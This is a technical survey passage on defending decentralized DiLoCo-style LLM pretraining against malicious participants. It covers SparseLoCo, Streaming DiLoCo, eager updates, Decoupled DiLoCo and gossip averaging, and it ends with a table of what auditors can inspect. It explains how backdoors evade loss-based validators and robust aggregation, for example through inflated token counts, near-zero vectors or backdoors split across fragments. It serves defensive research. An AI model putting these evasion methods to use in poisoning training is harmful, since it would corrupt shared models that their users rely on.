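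The Covenant-72B run used the same kind of scoring. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each 30-step round, and Gauntlet selected about 17 of them, with a maximum of 20. The validator ran its quick checks on every participant but measured the loss for only some, and it scaled the selected updates relative to their median length. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues conclude that open participation can approach the quality of conventional training at a similar scale. These scores suggest that nobody seriously damaged the model's general ability, but it could still contain a hidden backdoor.

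Loss tests take less compute relative to training as H grows. Calculating the loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step on a batch of the same size. Testing an update requires four such calculations, before and after the trial step on both assigned and other text, so it takes about as much compute as 1.3 training steps if the test batches are as large as a training batch. If the server tested every update, this would add 133% to the compute used for training at H = 1, 4.4% at H = 30 and 0.3% at H = 500. A longer round should also make the result clearer when workers have similar data, because useful progress grows faster than gradient noise.

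### Why a loss test can miss a backdoor

A loss test measures how the model behaves on the validator's text, which probably does not contain the attacker's trigger. Suppose the trigger appears in one of a million test passages and the backdoor adds 10 to the loss on that passage. The average loss rises by only 0.00001, which is far smaller than the ordinary differences between updates. Testing on assigned text does not help either, because the attacker can train on that text and also add the backdoor.

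Experiments by Su and colleagues show that a targeted change can have little effect on general test results. They tried to make an image classifier give the wrong answer for ten chosen images. All ten attacks succeeded, and the model's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. The same kind of attack on a language model also succeeded all ten times, while the model's accuracy at predicting tokens rose slightly. *Ghost in the Cloud* (ICLR 2026) reports that a single participant implanted triggers in a shared language model despite server-side checks.

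A replay could expose the extra training even if the auditor knew nothing about the trigger, because that training would change the submitted weights. But Gauntlet deliberately lets participants use additional data and adjust their settings. In the first half of the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the model improved faster than a conventional baseline, and Lidin and colleagues suggest that participants had processed more data or tuned their training to earn higher rewards. An organizer that wants to replay updates would have to make everyone follow the same recipe instead.

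## Compressed, staggered and asynchronous forms of DiLoCo

The comparisons and checks above mostly assume that all workers start a round from the same weights and submit their whole pseudo-gradients at the same time. Newer forms of DiLoCo drop one or more of these conditions to save bandwidth or avoid waiting. The papers that introduced them mainly measure speed and model quality, so our claims below about attackers and defenders are inferences from the algorithms, except for the finding of PoiSAFL, an attack on a related kind of federated learning.

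### SparseLoCo: sending only the largest changes

SparseLoCo reduces each submission to a few percent of the pseudo-gradient's entries. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, give each worker a buffer eᵢ for changes it has not yet sent. After H local steps, worker i updates the buffer, selects what to send (sᵢ) and subtracts it from the buffer. The last line is the update of the shared weights:

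eᵢ ← βeᵢ + Δᵢ

sᵢ = Q(Top(eᵢ))

eᵢ ← eᵢ − sᵢ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ) / k

Top keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each block of 4,096 weights and sets the others to zero. Q rounds each remaining entry to one of four values, which takes two bits. The buffer retains the unsent changes and the rounding errors, a technique known as error feedback, and β = 0.95 shrinks them by 5% per round.

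Suppose a block has four weights, the worker sends one entry per round, and we ignore rounding. The worker's first pseudo-gradient is (8, 3, −2, 1), so it sends the 8 and keeps (0, 3, −2, 1) in its buffer. Its second is (1, 3, −2, 1), which brings the buffer to (1, 5.85, −3.9, 1.95). The worker then sends 5.85 for the second weight, almost twice the distance that weight moved during the round.

In a test with 512 million parameters, eight workers and H = 15, SparseLoCo sent about 3% of the entries and reached a loss of 2.70, compared with 2.76 for DiLoCo and 2.69 for data-parallel training. Each submission was 17 megabytes instead of 512.

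At this density, a worker sends 128 of the 4,096 entries in each block. If two workers chose their entries independently, they would have only about four in common. With eight workers choosing independently, 78% of the weights would receive no value in each round, 20% would receive a value from one worker, and 2% from two or more. Honest workers' choices probably overlap more than this, because their updates are partly similar, but most weights that receive a value would still receive it from only one worker.

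Robust rules that treat each weight separately work badly on such submissions. The median would be zero for almost every weight, so training would nearly stop, and the trimmed mean would discard every value that only one worker sent. Comparing whole vectors is not much better. If two workers share four of their 128 entries and all entries have the same size, their cosine similarity is at most about 0.03, even if they agree on those four. A server could instead add up each worker's submissions over several rounds, since a worker tends to send the entries it omits in one round later.

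Sparse submissions also make a malicious change concentrated in a few weights less conspicuous, because honest workers submit changes to only a few weights too. Rounding to four values does not limit the size of the change, because the worker supplies the four values for each weight matrix.

### Unsent changes and the missing outer momentum

An honest SparseLoCo submission can contain changes from many earlier rounds. If a weight moves by the same amount every round and the worker sends it every 32nd round, the value it sends is about 16 times one round's movement, and the theoretical maximum is 20 times. A server that caps each weight's movement at γH, as we considered for DiLoCo, would have to raise the cap to 20γH, which would also let an attacker submit movements up to 20 times as large.

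An auditor who repeats the H local steps gets Δᵢ but also needs the old buffer to work out what the worker should have sent. As with the AdamW averages, the worker's hash has to cover this buffer, or the worker could invent one that justifies almost any submission. For the model with 10 billion weights, the buffer adds 40 gigabytes to the state. If the replay is not exact, rounding differences may also lead the auditor and the worker to select different entries when two are nearly equal, so the auditor should compare the buffers before the selection.

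SparseLoCo has no outer momentum, so a malicious contribution δ to the average moves the shared weights once, by ηδ, whereas DiLoCo's momentum eventually moves them by 7δ. After expelling the attacker, the operator has no contaminated momentum to repair, and any unsent malicious changes remain in the attacker's own buffer and never reach the model. Removing momentum from ordinary DiLoCo raised the loss in the same test from 2.760 to 2.868. SparseLoCo avoids this loss of quality because, as Sarfi and colleagues found, its buffer acts similarly to momentum by accumulating changes over several rounds.

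An operator that wants to keep momentum could store it separately for each worker. Sarfi and colleagues prove that averaging the workers' momentum vectors gives the same updates as DiLoCo's single vector. Separate vectors would also let the operator delete an expelled worker's momentum without changing anyone else's.

### Individual updates in shared storage

The Covenant-72B run used SparseLoCo with shared online storage, which left each submission open to inspection and recorded when it arrived. SparseLoCo does not itself provide this openness, since workers could instead add up their sparse updates in a ring, and then nobody would see the individual submissions.

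Compression makes workers' submissions much easier to collect and keep. At 3% density, a submission for a model with 10 billion weights takes up about a third of a gigabyte, compared with 40 gigabytes for a full pseudo-gradient. Eight workers' submissions from 128 rounds would fit in about 340 gigabytes instead of 41,000. An investigator who later discovers a backdoor could search the whole record for its origin. The organizer could also require every worker to publish a hash of its submission before anyone uploads, so that the last worker to upload cannot adapt its submission to the others.

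A single submission may also come from several people. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which participants with limited hardware can form a group that trains one copy of the model, with each member holding some of the layers. If the group submits a harmful update, the server cannot tell which member caused it without records of what the members sent one another during the local steps.

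These groups compress the data passing between their members, which introduces a systematic error into their pseudo-gradients. Large single sites do not have this error. The server would therefore receive two kinds of honest update, and a robust rule might reject the less common kind. Compression reduced quality modestly in Obeidi and colleagues' tests. The loss of a model with 512 million parameters rose from 2.73 to 2.82 when half of the eight copies used this compression.

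### Streaming DiLoCo: one part of the model at a time

Ordinary DiLoCo leaves the network idle for most of a round and then sends the entire model at once. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model into fragments of several layers each and synchronizes them at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, the workers synchronize the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on.

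Workers also keep training while a fragment's average is on its way. They receive it τ steps later and combine it with their own current weights:

new weights = α × (worker's own weights) + (1 − α) × (updated shared weights).

With α = 0, the worker discards its own updates to that fragment from the τ steps, while with α = 0.5 it keeps half the difference. The main experiments used τ = 1, and the researchers advise against more than five steps. They also round each entry of the pseudo-gradient to four bits. A model with a billion parameters trained on 250 billion tokens reached the same loss as data-parallel training, 2.45, while the workers exchanged 400 times less data.

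Each exchange contains only part of a worker's change. The server could put the latest fragments together, but they cover different periods. In the example, the first covers steps 0 to 100 and the second covers steps 50 to 150. A validator that tests one fragment's effect on the loss might also miss a backdoor split across several fragments, because the backdoor may not work until the last piece arrives. The attacker can adjust later pieces after seeing how the server combined the earlier ones.

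More frequent exchanges also help the defender. The billion-parameter model had eight fragments, so with H = 100 the server received one about every 12 steps. If one fragment looks suspicious, the server can reject the worker's other seven before they enter the model. It can also limit the length of each fragment's update, which prevents an attacker from concentrating the change allowed for the entire model in a few layers.

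Replaying a worker's training requires more of its own state in Streaming DiLoCo than in ordinary DiLoCo, where all workers share the starting weights and the auditor already has them. In Streaming DiLoCo, only the fragment that has just synchronized can match across workers, and even that fragment keeps some local differences when α is above zero. The auditor therefore needs a copy of the worker's other fragments and must insert each average at the step where the worker received it. The schedule is fixed before training begins, so a worker at least cannot invent convenient arrival times.

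An operator might want to keep the overlap but synchronize the whole model at once, so that complete updates are visible. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that when a model of about 1.5 billion parameters was trained this way with τ = 5, training diverged after about 900 steps with H = 100 and after about 500 with H = 30. Shorter overlaps might work, but these results suggest that synchronizing in fragments helps keep training stable as well as saving bandwidth.

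### Eager updates: averages that arrive a round late

*Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (Kale, Douillard and Donchev, 2025) extends the overlap to a whole round. Workers send their pseudo-gradients at the end of one round, immediately start the next, and apply the average when that round ends. Simply delaying the average hurts training, and in a test with a 500-million-parameter model it raised the loss from 2.67 to 3.01.

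The eager version reduces this damage by replacing the worker's own old contribution with its newest one. At the end of round t, worker i passes the following average to its outer optimizer:

(worker i's pseudo-gradient from round t + the other workers' pseudo-gradients from round t − 1) / k.

Suppose workers A, B and C submitted 6, 4.5 and 3 in the previous round, and A and B have now produced 2 and 1.5. A uses (2 + 4.5 + 3) / 3 = 3.17, while B uses (6 + 1.5 + 3) / 3 = 3.5. Because they use different averages, their copies of the model drift apart. Kale and colleagues did not force the copies to match in the simple delayed version, and found no benefit from averaging them periodically.

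The delay gives the server some time to examine a submission before other workers use it. Comparing updates or measuring their effect on the loss takes much less time than a full round, so these checks could finish in time if the network delivers the updates early enough. A replay takes as long as the round, so it can at best finish just as the average is due, and any time spent sending files makes it late.

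For a model with 10 billion parameters, Kale and colleagues assume 0.8 seconds per step, or 24 seconds for a round of 30 steps (H = 30). Sending the worker's 80 gigabytes of AdamW averages to an auditor over a link of 5 gigabits per second would alone take 128 seconds. By the time the auditor finds a false update, the honest workers will have applied it and trained the resulting model for several rounds. At H = 500, a round takes 400 seconds, and the auditor's finding would be about a third of a round late.

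Repair is also harder than in DiLoCo because each worker passes a different average to its outer optimizer and so has its own momentum vector. The operator would have to remove the malicious contribution from every worker's weights and momentum instead of from one shared copy.

### Decoupled DiLoCo: workers that do not wait

Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google used for its run across four U.S. regions, lets each worker train at its own speed. A central server called the syncer keeps the shared model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* describes how it combines the workers' contributions:

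1. Each worker trains continuously and reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for a minimum number of workers, called the quorum. If time allows, it waits a little longer so that more workers can join.
3. It collects the fragment from the workers that have reported and computes a weighted average.
4. It applies the outer optimizer and sends out the new fragment, which the workers insert without stopping.

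The experiments divided the model into 24 fragments, so at H = 24 one fragment was due at every step. The quorum was usually a single worker. If the only worker to report in time is malicious, the average is just its submission, and no robust rule can help. Protection against one malicious worker requires at least three reports.

The extra waiting time makes such cases less common and improves the model. In a test on two types of chip, a quorum of one gave an average text score of 51.4 without the extra waiting and 55.3 with it. Waiting for all eight workers gave 54.4 but left the hardware idle 16% of the time.

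The weights in the average are another weakness if the workers are not trustworthy, because workers report the numbers used to calculate them. A worker's weight is its number of tokens squared, divided by its number of steps. This gives more influence to workers that process more text, especially in large batches. If one of eight equal workers claims twice as many tokens as it processed, its share of the total weight rises from 12.5% to 36%, and if it claims ten times as many, to 93%. A syncer that knows each site's batch size and hardware could reject such claims.

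For most of the model, the syncer also averages the lengths and directions of the pseudo-gradients separately. As in the original DiLoCo experiments with clustered shards, honest workers' pseudo-gradients were almost perpendicular, so a plain average of eight vectors of length R would be only about 0.35R long. The Google team's rule instead scales each vector to length 1, averages the results to get a direction, and gives the combined update the average of the original lengths, here R.

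With this rule, a very long submission cannot dominate the direction of the combined update, but it still increases the update's length. A very short submission has as much influence on the direction as any other. If seven honest vectors have length R and the malicious one is close to zero, the attacker still shifts the result by about 0.31R. A limit on length would not detect this, and comparing directions would not reliably detect it either, because the honest vectors have so little in common.

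Attackers could also exploit recovery from hardware failures. A worker that has been offline for a long time gets its new state directly from another worker. A malicious worker could send altered weights or AdamW averages, causing an honest recovering worker to submit harmful updates. The syncer can check the weights against its own copy, but it has no copy of the AdamW averages.

The result of an asynchronous run depends on when each message arrived, which would normally make replay impossible. Decoupled DiLoCo attaches counters to its messages that show how far each sender had progressed, and it can repeat a run exactly from a log. The Google team built this for reliability and debugging. An auditor could use the same log, provided the syncer keeps it and a suspected worker cannot alter it.

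### What PoiSAFL adds

*PoiSAFL* (USENIX Security 2025) studies attacks on semi-asynchronous federated learning, in which the server combines updates from the workers that finish first instead of waiting for all of them. It found that the resulting inconsistency among honest updates helps attackers hide malicious ones, even when the server uses a robust defense.

The same should be true to some extent of Decoupled DiLoCo. Its workers take different numbers of steps between synchronizations, and some return from failures with old weights and optimizer state. An unusual fragment could therefore come from an attack, a slow chip or a recent restart.

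*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* states that its method never applies a gradient from an earlier version of the model, though some asynchronous methods do. The syncer also tracks when each worker last received a fragment. It could compare a worker with others that have taken a similar number of steps, but with eight workers there may be only one or two such workers.

### Gossip averaging: one or two partners

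In GASLoC, the method of Cagnasso and colleagues, each worker takes its local steps, averages its weights with those of one or two random partners, and passes the change to its own outer optimizer. Each worker gets new partners every round, so information gradually spreads through the whole group without a central server or an average over all workers.

For a model with 551 million parameters, eight workers and H = 30, GASLoC matched DiLoCo's loss of 2.64 with two partners and reached 2.67 with one. With 16 workers, GASLoC's loss was 2.72 with two partners and 2.81 with one, compared with 2.67 for DiLoCo.

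Each worker has very little information to judge its partners. With one partner, it has only two models to compare, and a malicious partner supplies half of the average instead of an eighth. With two partners, it could take the median of three values for each weight, which would limit the influence of one malicious partner but not two. A worker could also use its own model as a reference and limit how far any partner can move its weights.

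When each worker averages with only one partner, a false submission initially reaches fewer workers. Suppose one of eight workers adds a vector D to its submission, the others average without momentum, and the group expels the attacker right after the round. The partner's weights move by D/2, and further exchanges spread this shift among the seven honest workers until each has moved by D/14. In ordinary DiLoCo, every worker moves by D/8 immediately.

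But the group also takes longer to recognize the attacker, because each honest worker meets it in only one round out of seven on average, or about 18 times in 128 rounds. To build a complete record, the workers would have to publish their submissions or at least hashes of them. They also need to draw partners by a method nobody can manipulate, since an attacker that chose its own partners could keep targeting the same worker.

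Unequal step counts make submissions harder to compare, and in GASLoC the counts can differ greatly. In one test, a worker with a slow connection took one local step per round while the others took 30.

### What an auditor can see in each variant

The following table assumes that the operator collects individual updates rather than only their sum. Every replay requires the training text, the random seeds and the worker's AdamW averages, so the last column lists only what else the auditor needs.

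| Variant | What is visible | When | From how many workers | What to store for a replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original DiLoCo | The whole pseudo-gradient | At the end of each round | All | The shared starting weights |
| SparseLoCo | The largest entries, about 3% in the test above, including changes left over from earlier rounds | At the end of each round | All that submit | The shared starting weights and the worker's buffer of unsent changes |
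| Streaming DiLoCo | One fragment, rounded to four bits per entry | Several times per round, on a fixed schedule | All | The worker's own starting weights and each average it received |
| Eager updates | The whole pseudo-gradient | During the next round, before the other workers apply it | All | The worker's own starting weights and outer momentum, and the delayed averages |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | One fragment, with the worker's reported steps and tokens | At every step in the 2026 experiments | Between one and all, depending on who reports in time | The worker's own starting weights and a log of when each message arrived |
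| GASLoC | A partner's full weights | At the end of each round | One or two partners | The worker's own starting weights and outer momentum, its partners' weights, the random pairings and its number of steps |
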